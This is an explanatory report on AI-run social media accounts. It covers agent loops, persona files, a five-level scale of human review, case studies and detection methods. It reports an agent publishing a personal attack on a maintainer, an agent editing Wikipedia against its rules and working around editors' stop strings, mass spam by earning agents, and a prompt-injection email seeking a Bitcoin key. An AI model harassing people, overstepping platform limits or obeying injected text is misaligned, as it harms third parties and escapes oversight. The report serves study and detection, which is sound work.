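# Autonomous AI Personas and Bot Accounts on Social Platforms

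## What AI-run accounts are and how they work

An AI-run account is a social media account for which a language model writes the messages and a program posts them. It looks much like any other account to other users, with a name, a picture and a biography, and it posts and answers people who reply. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the account and is responsible for it. The account's name, biography, style and opinions make up its persona, which may openly describe a machine or present an invented human being.

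Operators use these accounts to answer customers, advertise, entertain, and sometimes run influence operations, which are organised attempts to change opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind them. Accounts that post automatically are much older than language models, but software can now give fitting answers to messages nobody foresaw, and the programs for doing this are now free.

### From language model to agent

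A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To produce an answer, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training on examples of good answers makes it follow instructions, such as a request for a cheerful two-line reply to a stranger's post about bread.

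A language model cannot run an account on its own. It only takes in and produces text, and it has no clock, no connection to a website and no record of what it wrote an hour ago. Ordinary software supplies these, and the combination is an agent, a language model in a software loop that lets it observe, decide and act repeatedly without a new instruction each time. *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, by the computer scientist Cohney (2026), explains how the loop works. (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.) The model's output can be a command instead of an answer. The software runs the command, pastes the result back into the conversation as if the user had typed it, and has the model continue, repeating this until the task is finished. A command can edit a document, fetch a feed or publish a post.

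OpenClaw is one program that packages all this. It is an assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to the messaging services they already use. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), its page on the code-sharing site had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 81,000 forks (copies that others can modify). A nonprofit foundation now looks after the program under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. OpenClaw's own figure for new agents is 4.5 million a week. None of these figures counts social media accounts. Cohney describes the intended use as help with email, calendars and text messages, and most installations may never post in public, but the program will also run a public account for anyone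 who sets it up to do so.

### The agent loop

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* defines the loop as the run that "turns a message into actions and a reply". On a social feed, one pass goes like this.

First, a notification, such as a mention of the account, or a timer wakes the software. The agent program OpenClaw used a timer called the heartbeat, which normally started a run every 30 minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. Its developers have since retired the heartbeat. New installations now get a scheduled job named "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider sets another interval, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Other agent programs work similarly. An example in the Hermes Agent manual, in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, uses a timer that fires every ten minutes.

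The software then fetches the feed. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked on Moltbook in early 2026. The operator installed an instruction file, which led the agent to add a line to its recurring checklist. From then on, the agent downloaded a second file from Moltbook's server every half hour and followed the steps in it, which were to look at the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps write a new post, and then stop.

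An agent's persona and memory are both stored as plain text files. OpenClaw keeps the persona in a file named SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends keeping the file short and filling it with tone, opinions, humour, boundaries and a default level of bluntness. The ready-made template, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md*, includes instructions to have opinions, to disagree, and to check before any public action that nobody asked for. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk". The software gives the model these files at each run, so an operator can change an account's character in a minute with a text editor. The agent can also edit the files, including its operating instructions, so a persona may drift without the operator changing it.

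The model uses all this to produce either a draft or a fixed code word that means not to post, which the software discards. The software posts any draft, although some operators have a person read it first. The software then records what it did and, on later passes, how people reacted.

### One cycle of one account

Suppose a small flour mill runs an account named Crumb Desk on a site where people discuss home baking. Its biography reads "Automated baking helper, run by the mill". In the persona file, the mill's owner asks for short answers, dry humour and a consistent dislike of recipes with too much yeast, and rules out medical advice.

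At two o'clock on a hot afternoon, the timer starts the software. It gathers the persona file, the memory notes and a checklist, fetches the forty posts that have appeared since half past one, and sends everything to the model as one long text. Most of the posts need no reply. In one, a user named Petra complains that her loaf has spread across the tray for the second week running. The model first outputs a command to search the notes for Petra. The software runs it and returns a note from June that she has a top-floor kitchen and likes a wet dough. The model then drafts a reply explaining that a warm kitchen speeds up the yeast and advising Petra to cut the first rise by an hour. A second command posts the reply. Once the site confirms the post, the software records in the notes that Petra was advised to shorten the rise and that the result is unknown. The run then ends, and the model itself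 stores nothing from it.

At half past two the timer goes off again. Three people have liked the reply, and Petra has answered that the next loaf must wait until Saturday. The software saves both facts in its notes. When Petra posts a taller loaf on Saturday, Crumb Desk will appear to remember the conversation, because the software will have added the old note to the model's prompt before it drafts a reply. The model is the same one as in June, and only the text in its prompt has changed. An operator more interested in reach than in baking could use the same notes to track which phrasings drew the most replies.

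Instructions, notes and strangers' posts all reach the model as text, and as Cohney points out, the agent cannot reliably tell its owner's commands from somebody else's. Cohney's example is an email that asks any bot reading it to send back the owner's Bitcoin key. Someone could try something similar in a reply to one of Crumb Desk's posts. So when an account's behavior suddenly changes, the operator may not be responsible.

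Evidence from early 2026 suggests that such agents do little unless someone writes them a checklist. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks, each with its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server, while twenty researchers probed them for weaknesses. The agents could have added their own tasks to the timer's checklist and worked through them, but they almost never did. Instead, they asked people for detailed instructions, and even an agent told to act autonomously did this. Faulty software may partly explain the behavior, since scheduled tasks often failed to run, but the researchers saw no change after an upgrade fixed some of the problems. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared Moltbook's instruction files over time and found a compatible result. Agents ignored general encouragement, such as advice to upvote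 good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Agents may come to take more initiative, but for now, if an account argues with strangers all night, the most likely explanation is that a person wrote instructions telling it to.

### Scripts, paid staff and what the model changed

Older automated accounts ran on scripts. A programmer wrote the sentences in advance and set rules for when to send them, such as a greeting at eight every morning or a slogan whenever a post contained a certain word. A scripted Crumb Desk, set to react to "sourdough", would recommend strong white flour to a man whose post was about the starter his late mother left him. Scripts cost next to nothing and can run around the clock, but their output is repetitive. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding bots that use language models, lists repetitive, template-like text with a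 limited vocabulary among the signs that early detection methods looked for.

Human-staffed troll operations, in which people post under false names for pay, had the opposite strengths. A paid writer can follow a thread, understand jokes and keep up an argument for days, but can manage only so many conversations in a shift, so doubling the conversations means roughly doubling the payroll. The usual example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. It uses the case to illustrate how cost, pace and slow revision limit any operation that depends on human labour.

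An account run by a language model can reply to a particular post as a paid writer would, at any hour and in languages the operator does not speak. A thousand such accounts can post without sharing a single sentence. This can make them harder to detect because, as Schroeder and colleagues note, searches for coordinated accounts generally rely on finding activity too similar to be independent. Somebody still has to pay for the computing behind every run, but the cost of writing no longer depends on wages.

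Operators of AI-run accounts still have to register them, and platforms commonly ask for an email address or phone number first. Phone numbers cost money, and hundreds of sign-ups from one network address attract notice. Platforms can see and count these addresses, numbers and sign-ups however well the AI writes. Shapira and colleagues encouraged their agents to open email accounts and found that this took a great deal of human help, although one agent set up an email service alone after hours of trial and error. Even Moltbook, which was built for agents, had a human verify each one by email and through a post on X (formerly Twitter).

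A new account has no followers, and running it with a language model does not supply any. The Russian case can be read as less alarming than Schroeder and colleagues suggest. If most of the material went to a small fraction of users, part of the operation's problem was distribution, and making text easier to produce does not solve that. Better replies might help somewhat, because people reading a popular post may also see a good reply beneath it.

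### Four separate questions

People who call an account "a bot" often mean several things at once. Wang and colleagues, for example, define social bots as automated accounts designed to mimic humans and influence discussion. That is a reasonable definition for their purpose, but it settles three matters in one phrase, and Crumb Desk, which is automated and imitates nobody, falls outside it. It is safer to ask four questions and answer each on its own evidence:

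- Is the account automated, in that software posts its messages?
- Is it disclosed, in that readers can see what runs it and for whom?
- Is it coordinated with other accounts under a common plan?
- Is its purpose harmful?

Crumb Desk, a labelled and useful bot, shows that the answers are independent. Each later row in the table changes only one thing about it.

| Account | Automated | Disclosed | Coordinated | Harmful purpose |
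|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crumb Desk as described | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A mill employee answers the same questions by hand, under the mill's name | **No** | Yes | No | No |
| Crumb Desk without the word "automated" or the mill's name | Yes | **No** | No | No |
| Crumb Desk and eleven labelled sister accounts, one per language, with shared notes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| A labelled Crumb Desk whose owner has it tell people with coeliac disease that wheat flour is safe for them | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |

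In the third row, hiding that the account is AI-run may wrong the reader, even if the baking advice is good. That is a reason for a disclosure rule, which a platform can adopt without proving that the operator meant harm.

The troll office is not automated or disclosed, but it is coordinated and harmful. A ban on automation would miss it and would remove Crumb Desk. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, based its own category, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", on disclosure and coordination. The term covers networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people, whether staff or software writes the posts. An AI swarm, a set of AI-run accounts with lasting identities that pursue a shared goal and adapt with little oversight, can fall under the same rule if its identities are false. Schroeder and colleagues warn about such swarms, but also allow that personal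 AI tools with clear disclosure and no impersonation might help more people take part in civic life, such as those who lack the time or the command of the language.

The questions also call for different evidence. Posting records and software traces help show whether an account is automated. Reading the profile and checking that the named operator exists may be enough to assess disclosure. Investigators can detect coordination only by comparing accounts, and Schroeder and colleagues concede that a real grassroots campaign can produce the same sudden bursts of activity. Investigators usually have to infer purpose from what the account urges people to do and who pays for it. A tool that estimates whether a machine wrote a post helps only with the question of automation, and only partly, since plenty of people paste a chatbot's text into accounts they run by hand.

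## Establishing how much a human reviews

Some accounts called "autonomous" post only messages that a person has approved, while others may keep posting for months after anyone last checked them. A moderator needs to tell them apart because the difference affects how soon anyone will stop a harmful message, and whether the operator chose to publish it or failed to check it.

### A scale of five levels

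Classification works best on one message or one short stretch of activity, because the same account can post some things with human review and others without it. Four questions apply to each message: who chose the goal behind it, who wrote the words, who saw them before they went out, and who would notice afterwards if they did damage. The answers to the last three determine which of five levels the message belongs to. The table uses Crumb Desk, the flour mill's baking account, as the example.

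| Level | What happens | Crumb Desk at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human writes | The mill's owner types every reply, and software at most schedules them |
| 2 | A human approves each message | The model drafts, and the owner reads each draft before releasing it |
| 3 | A human approves batches or samples | The owner skims the day's drafts together, or reads one in twenty |
| 4 | The agent posts and a human could look | Replies go out at once, and the owner scrolls through them some evenings |
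| 5 | Nobody looks | The owner has forgotten the program, which still runs on an old computer |

An account at level 1 is not AI-run, but the scale includes that level because people sometimes pose as agents. At level 3, any draft the reviewer skips goes out as it would at level 4, so it matters how many the reviewer skips. Levels 4 and 5 look the same from outside. One way to separate them is to ask the operator who would notice a bad post, and how soon. If the operator cannot name anyone, level 5 is the safer assumption.

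The operator's goal belongs in a separate note. An operator who orders an attack on someone and one who asks for baking tips but gets an attack are both at level 4 if neither reads the result, but the first is far more to blame. The agents that researchers watched in early 2026 did little without detailed instructions, so there is usually a human goal to find, though it may be very broad.

Each answer also needs a source. The strongest sources are records that neither the operator nor the agent controls, such as the platform's logs. Operators know what they did but may lie about it. An agent's own text is the weakest source, because the model's only information about its operator is what its prompt contains, and it can answer fluently even when the prompt doesn't cover the question. When the evidence is limited, recording a range of levels is more honest than recording a single one.

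### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The fullest record of an agent acting on its own initiative comes from the person it attacked, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to the library. According to Shambaugh's series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he turned it down because the project requires a human in the loop for new code and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a 1,100-word post on its own blog. In that post, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice, according to a link post of the same title as Shambaugh's series (Willison, 2026).

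The operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders, and blog often so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator said they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. As Shambaugh prints the statement, one line reads "I did tell it what to say", but the denials before and after it suggest that a "not" is missing.

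If the statement is true, the post is at level 4, because a human chose the general goal, the agent wrote and published the attack, and the operator could read it afterwards on the blog. The admission is unflattering, which makes it slightly more credible, but neglect is still easier to admit than harassment.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the operator's honesty. Shambaugh used public GitHub data to reconstruct the agent's activity and found an unbroken run of 59 hours, at regular intervals day and night, with the attack eight hours in. One person could have approved everything in that run only by getting almost no sleep for two and a half days. This is good evidence about the account as a whole but weaker evidence about the attack, because an operator could easily still have been awake after eight hours. Shambaugh also points out that the agent researched and wrote its long posts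 faster than a human could by hand, and that the attack stayed online after the agent published an apology, which suggests that nobody was managing the blog. However, nobody can verify who the operator is, no logs exist beyond the GitHub activity, and the operator could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours.

Shambaugh's own estimate is a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The 20% covers two situations at different levels of the scale. The post would be at level 2 if the operator read it and allowed it, but at level 4 with a malicious goal if the operator ordered the attack and never read the post.

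It is also unclear here who chose the goal. The agent's persona file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but the operator did not know when they were added, and the agent may have added them itself. The agent's own comments do not help, because in one of them it attributed a piece of guidance to its operator and also, as Shambaugh reads it, to itself. Shambaugh advises against giving that comment much weight.

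### The agent that edited Wikipedia

In March 2026 volunteer editors blocked TomWikiAssist, another OpenClaw agent, which had been editing Wikipedia and creating articles on subjects such as AI safety without the approval the site requires for bots. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, editors flagged its writing on 6 March, and the agent then identified itself as an AI on its user page. After the block it posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, also lost access to its talk page, and moved on to a blog and Moltbook.

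The agent's operator, a technology executive named Bryan Jacobs, has said he thought Wikipedia lacked important material that the agent could add, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) adds that he told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. The agent's blog post *The Interrogation* (2026) likewise says that Jacobs "set a direction and I made the specific choices". Jacobs and the agent therefore agree that he set the goal, but the agent's blog is the only source for the claim that nobody approved the individual edits.

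There is also a hint that someone was watching the agent. Editors twice posted a string of characters meant to make its underlying model, Claude, stop responding. The agent stopped after the first attempt but continued after the second. The Wikipedian reports that an editor then searched the project's public code history and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. This evidence is more useful than anything Jacobs or the agent wrote, because neither of them volunteered it. It puts the edits at level 4, with a human who looked at least once.

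The angry blog posts that made the story famous are harder to assign a level. Jacobs told the news site 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. Gizmodo concludes that the bot was performing at its owner's behest, but Jacobs's statement is too tentative to support that. If he did make the suggestion, he chose the subject, but we still wouldn't know whether he read the posts before they appeared, so they could be anywhere from level 2 to level 4.

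Some Wikipedia editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was a real bot. One editor replied that they would proceed the same way against a human pretending to be a bot. That reasoning is sensible for deciding on a block, but less helpful to an editor who wants to know whether a person will see a warning.

### Agents with no identified operator

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2 September 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails that a pair of self-described AI agents had sent him. The sender of the first said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 under three rules, one of which was never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. If that is true, a human set the goal and the limits, and the agent decided that Schneier would want to hear how it had gone. The sender of the second described a survey of sign-up forms but did not say who had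 asked for it.

In Schneier's post, no operator confirms any of this. The first email linked to a ledger of the agent's activity, but the ledger came from the same source as the email. When a reader asked whether a person might be posing as an autonomous agent, Schneier answered "Possibly", and added that both emails read like AI writing. Style is some evidence of who wrote the emails, but not of whether anyone read them before they were sent. They could therefore belong anywhere from level 2 to level 5, or at level 1 if a person skillfully imitated AI writing.

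Andy's *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*, an undated post on a site for software developers, offers even less evidence. Andy identifies itself as an agent built on Claude. It reports that mastodon.social, one of the separately run servers that make up the Mastodon network, suspended its account because the server does not host generative AI accounts, even though the account was labelled as a bot. The agent's post is the only evidence here for the suspension. It mentions an operator who gives direction but does not explain what the direction was or whether the operator reads anything.

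The moderators of mastodon.social didn't need to find out how much a human reviewed, because their rule, as the post quotes it, excludes generative AI accounts no matter how closely a human supervises them. Matplotlib's rule, which requires a human in the loop, is more permissive but much harder to enforce, because someone has to verify that a human is involved.

### iLands, where the platform supplies the motive

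iLands is a service on which people create agents that then look for paid work online. In September 2026 its agents began writing to strangers in large numbers. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) is a first-hand report by the journalist Ernie Smith, who got more than a dozen offers of research help in three days, typically for about $25. Jeff Sebo, an academic who works on AI consciousness, counted roughly 40 emails in a week, according to Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*.

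The founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and wrote that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. This is the company's own account, but it may well be true, because the design made an order unnecessary. In a statement that Smith (2026) reproduced on Mastodon, Tang explained that each agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits and spends about 230 a day on average. When the balance reaches zero, the agent stops until someone revives it. At that rate, an agent has about 13 to 43 days to find income, depending on its starting balance. Tang put the number of agents at over 27,000. Agents with a deadline, an email address and instructions to support themselves will probably start emailing people, with thousands of them emailing the same people.

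At least two human parties contributed to the goal, the users who set up the agents and the company that required the agents to earn enough to cover their own costs. Any one user may read every email or none, and the reports don't include enough detail to tell which. The company acted only after recipients complained, when it added an unsubscribe link and said it was reviewing limits on how often agents can send emails. This fits level 4 for the platform as a whole, and quite possibly level 5 for many individual agents.

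Evidence that iLands agents also register social media accounts is second-hand. The moderator of the Mastodon server The Wandering Shop, who posts as proprietor (2026), wrote on 14 September that other servers were getting a wave of sign-up spam, and that following this up had led to Tedium's article. The moderator thought The Wandering Shop had avoided the spam because newcomers must ask to join. A server administrator with the same problem would want sign-up records that tie particular accounts to iLands before blaming the company.

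### Truth Terminal and the meaning of approval

It is hard to establish how much a human reviews the posts of Truth Terminal, an X account that became famous in 2024, even though its operator talks freely. A language model writes the posts, which are about forests, memes and the future of AI. Traders created a cryptocurrency in response, and the account's share of the tokens came to be worth over a million dollars, according to Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. The story of a machine that made itself rich spread widely. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, an encyclopedia entry on the creator, describes a chatbot that runs its own account "without human involvement".

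Ayrey, however, has consistently described the bot's posting as supervised. In July 2024 he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet" (Know Your Meme). That October, a user proposed attaching a note to one of the posts, explaining that the bot writes and its creator curates and posts (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). A year later, the BBC Future article *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reported that the model could read its feed and draft replies but could not post without Ayrey's input. He told the BBC that full autonomy would be easy to switch on but "irresponsible".

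That puts Truth Terminal at level 2. Ayrey's word deserves more weight than usual because he contradicted a story of machine independence that was worth money. But there are no public logs, and "input" and "curates" are vague. Reading 60 posts a day at 30 seconds each takes half an hour. If Ayrey picked each post from ten candidates, he would have had to read for five hours a day, and the account's personality would owe a good deal to his taste. Both arrangements are level 2, but a researcher who wants to know how the model behaves on its own should be wary of the second.

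### Why operators misreport the level

Truth Terminal shows that appearing autonomous can be profitable. Shambaugh lists attention and trolling among the reasons MJ Rathbun's operator might have faked the bot's autonomy. He also notes that somebody created a RATHBUN coin within two hours of the story spreading, though he suspects opportunists. Claiming autonomy also helps an operator avoid blame. Gizmodo reports that people directed many of the Moltbook posts that looked spontaneous.

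Other operators run agents on sites that restrict bots or require human review, which gives them a motive to exaggerate their role and claim that they read everything. Such lies are hard to document because, when one succeeds, the account looks like an ordinary user's. The Wikipedian observes that an agent can easily keep to a human pace, so a modest posting rate proves little. A promise to check content doesn't always mean that a human will check it. On TomWikiAssist's user page, the agent itself promised to verify the accuracy and sourcing of everything the account added.

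The term "semi-autonomous" makes misreporting easier because people use it for different arrangements. The proposed note on X described Truth Terminal as "semi-autonomous" because a human selected and posted its messages. Shambaugh uses the same word for a case where an operator orders an attack and leaves the rest to the agent, and it also appears in descriptions of a covert posting pipeline in Bangladesh. An operator who answers "semi-autonomous" should still have to answer the four questions.

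### Approval that becomes a formality

An operator can also move down the scale without lying to anyone. Suppose a company's accounts produce 1,000 drafts a day and its policy is that a person approves each one. At 30 seconds per draft, this takes eight hours and twenty minutes, more than a full working day with no breaks. Even then, 30 seconds is only enough to read a short reply and glance at the post it answers. Checking a factual claim would take minutes. If the reviewer has only an hour a day, each draft gets 3.6 seconds, and most of the messages are in practice at level 4 even though the policy still describes level 2.

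The company could openly move to level 3 and have the reviewer properly read a random 50 drafts each day, which takes 25 minutes. That is more honest, but it stops few harmful drafts. If ten of the day's 1,000 drafts are harmful, a sample of 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time, and on average the reviewer will catch one every two days while nineteen go out. Sampling is a reasonable way to learn how often an account produces harmful drafts. To prevent harm, the operator needs a filter that sends the riskiest drafts to the reviewer first, and the quality of that filter then matters more than the reviewer's diligence.

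Volume is only one reason operators review less. People also tire of approving things that nearly always turn out fine. MJ Rathbun's operator had only one agent, which asked how to handle replies, and still told it to stop asking.

A claim that a human reviews every draft, such as the one by the Zurich researchers who ran a persuasion experiment on Reddit in 2025, should be supported with figures. An integrity team or regulator that can demand records should ask how many drafts each reviewer handled per hour, when they opened and approved each one, and how many they edited or rejected. Approvals in bursts of fifty, or a month without a rejection, suggest that nobody is reading the drafts. If the operator agrees, a more direct test is to add a few plainly unacceptable drafts to the queue, with posting disabled for them, and count how many the reviewer rejects.

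## Finding AI-run accounts and estimating their number

To check how much of an account's output a human reviews, an investigator needs a suspect account and, usually, some cooperation from its operator. A platform starts with neither, does not know what share of its millions of accounts are AI-run, and cannot investigate them all. It can look for evidence in an account's writing, its history and timing, its technical traces, and its links to other accounts. A network of accounts from 2023 left all four kinds of evidence, and researchers still test their detectors on it.

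### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described a group of Twitter accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT. They found the group by searching for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used at the time when refusing a request. The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Of 100 accounts they checked by hand, 76 probably belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news websites, including one called fox8.news. Yang and Menczer then collected every account that linked to any of the three, 1,140 in total.

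The refusals reached Twitter because nobody was filtering the model's output. The accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 of these slips, 81% of which were refusals to write something harmful. A simple keyword filter would have stopped them, as Yang and Menczer point out, and an operator whose model never refused would not have needed one. The fox8 findings therefore describe an operator who made an elementary mistake in 2023. This search would have missed a more careful operator with the same accounts.

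### The text of a message

Filters once caught scripted bots by their repeated sentences. Language models can word each post differently, so detectors now look for subtler patterns. Some use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, because generated text tends to contain more predictable words than human writing. Others are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples whatever features distinguish the two kinds of text.

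Classifiers can distinguish AI-written replies from human ones fairly well under favourable conditions. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine freely available models write replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies. Its accuracy was at least 85% at first, and still 70–80% after the researchers tried several ways to make the models sound more human. Differences in emotional tone were the hardest to remove, and a reply's toxicity was among the best clues to its origin on all three sites. However, eight of the nine models were small, and the classifier was trained on output from the same models it had to recognise, whereas a platform rarely knows which model an operator uses.

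A detector can do little better than chance on unfamiliar material. *CrisisFake* (2026) reports that a published detector for social media text had an AUC of only 0.521 on posts about disasters. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so random guessing would give 0.5. At its normal setting, this detector would have wrongly flagged more than a third of the human posts. Another detector wrongly flagged only 1.4% of the human posts, but it caught only 1.8% of the AI ones. Performance also depends on which model wrote the text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) reports that a detector called Binoculars had an AUC of at least 0.88 on text from several models but only 0.55 on text from Claude. The same review cites evidence that detectors are more likely to wrongly flag text by non-native English speakers.

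Detectors are also improving. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), 15 language models of different ages classified texts from 15 generators and 1,000 texts by people. Some older models classified nearly everything as human and others flagged too many human texts, while most of the newest made few errors of either kind. These results may not carry over to two-line replies. When Yang and Menczer tried OpenAI's detector on tweets, "thank you" and "amen" both scored over 60 out of 100.

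A platform has to set its detector very strictly because a person who is wrongly flagged may lose their account. *NormDetect* (2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.1% as an example, or one wrong flag per thousand human posts, and requires that rate to hold in every section of a site. A low average can hide a higher rate in a forum where people happen to write like a model. Detectors set this strictly are easy to evade. Binoculars caught 75.5% of AI text originally, but only 2% to 4.2% once the posts were altered to evade it. A cleaning step repaired the altered posts without adding false alarms, but operators will probably try other alterations.

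### Account history and timing

Operators of older bots tended to register accounts in bulk and use them soon afterwards. These accounts were new, had few followers, and posted a great deal. Using a language model to write an appealing biography does not change the account's creation date, which the platform sets.

In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested how well account history alone can identify bots. The data were 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of which human reviewers had labeled as bots after looking at the profiles. Katyal trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on 24 features such as account age, follower counts and the number of digits in the username. It reached an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for a version that used only the biography and one post. Adding that text to the account features raised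 the AUC by 0.004. On accounts held back for testing, the history-only version wrongly flagged 3.4% of the humans and missed 11.8% of the bots. Rewriting the bots' tweets to look more human necessarily made no difference to its results, because none of its features depended on the tweets.

These scores are weaker evidence about AI-run accounts than the paper's date suggests, because the accounts come from 2017 and 2018 and none of the bots used a modern language model. About 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, which Twitter then reserved for notable people, so part of the task was to tell public figures from spam. Account age, the most important feature, can also mislead. Katyal's bots were about four years old on average and the humans between six and seven, but most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old. Operators can get old accounts or let new ones age. Meta's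 *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that the company believes someone was storing for later use.

Posting times can help reveal automation. Scripts posted at unusually even intervals, and an agent that runs every half hour may do the same, so researchers have also used timing to study the agents on Moltbook. But an operator can vary the schedule, and many people schedule their posts. The order of an account's actions can be more informative than their timing. TRACE-Bot, a detector by Wang and colleagues, turns an account's activity into a string of letters, with different letters for original posts, reposts and replies, and then compresses the string like a computer file. If an account always posts once and then replies three times, its string shrinks a lot, usually more than a person's would.

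TRACE-Bot, published in April 2026, combines this with profile data and scores from two AI-text detectors. A small language model, GPT-2, processes the words in the profile, a simpler neural network processes the numbers, and a final classifier combines the two. TRACE-Bot was 98.46% accurate on a dataset of the 1,140 fox8 accounts and as many humans. That works out to missing three of the 228 bots in the test and wrongly flagging four of the 228 humans. Its accuracy was 97.50% on BotSim-24, a dataset with simulated bots.

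Wang and colleagues also tested each type of evidence separately, and the results make the headline figures less impressive:

| Evidence used | Accuracy on fox8 data | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile data only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Sequence of activity only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile alone did as well as the full system on one dataset and slightly better on the other. A possible reason for the fox8 result is that its bots were active in 2023 and mostly advertised an interest in cryptocurrency, while its humans came from four older collections whose tweets predate ChatGPT by years. A classifier could score very well by separating those two groups without learning much about AI. The fox8 bots were also the only real AI-run accounts in the test. Their data were three years old when the paper appeared,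 and they all seem to have belonged to one careless operator.

### Technical traces

A platform can see the network addresses, phone numbers and devices behind its accounts, and often which program sent a post. Fifty accounts that share a device probably share an operator. More convincing text doesn't hide this evidence, but outsiders can seldom see it, so published studies rarely measure how well it works for detection and must rely on public evidence instead. In the fox8 case, for example, somebody registered the three websites within two days of each other in February 2023, and all three ran from the same internet address.

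Technical traces are good evidence that accounts share an origin but poor evidence that an AI runs them. A single OpenClaw agent running on a home laptop has the same IP address as the rest of the household. A charity that posts through scheduling software leaves signs of automation even though its staff write every word. A platform can reduce this confusion by giving labelled bots an official way to post, because software that imitates a person's browser is then less likely to have an innocent explanation.

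### Links between accounts

Investigators can also compare accounts by looking at who follows whom, who replies to whom, and which links and hashtags they share. The fox8 accounts looked human individually, and Botometer, then a standard bot detector for Twitter, caught almost none of them. But the connections among them were very odd. On average, they followed about 13 others in the network and had about as many followers within it. These numbers varied little between accounts, whereas real follower counts vary enormously. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, about twelve times the figure for a comparison group of accounts that had posted the same telltale phrase.

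Shared wording is a much less reliable link now that models can vary it, but accounts with a common purpose still have to promote something in common, such as a website, a candidate or one another. The Observatory on Social Media, the researchers' own centre, concludes in its summary, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, that coordination patterns can reveal these accounts where text classifiers fail. This is plausible, since the shared websites led from a handful of suspects to more than a thousand. But Yang and Menczer mapped the dense network after they had the list, so they did not test how many unrelated groups, such as fan clubs, a search for dense networks across all of Twitter would find alongside fox8. Coordination patterns also cannot reveal an account that works alone, like the flour mill's baking helper.

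Each kind of evidence fails differently, which is a reason to combine them. *MAG-Bot* (2026) describes an account with a plausible academic identity and polite, natural posts. A single language model classified it as human with a confidence of 0.88. The MAG-Bot system used separate models to analyse the account's behaviour, text and context. Another model then combined their reports and correctly classified the account as a bot, with a confidence of only 0.58. The method helped most with accounts that had a coherent persona but little activity. It also wrongly flagged more institutional accounts run by people. A small museum that posts rarely and only about its exhibitions, for example, looks much like a bot with a coherent persona and little activity.

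### How well people spot AI accounts

Platforms also rely on users to report suspicious accounts and on moderators to judge them, but people do this badly from text alone. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected judgements from 1,054 people on news texts written by humans and by six language models. Participants could not reliably tell the human texts from the AI ones. Their accuracy also fell after about 30 texts in a row, which is a problem for moderators with long queues.

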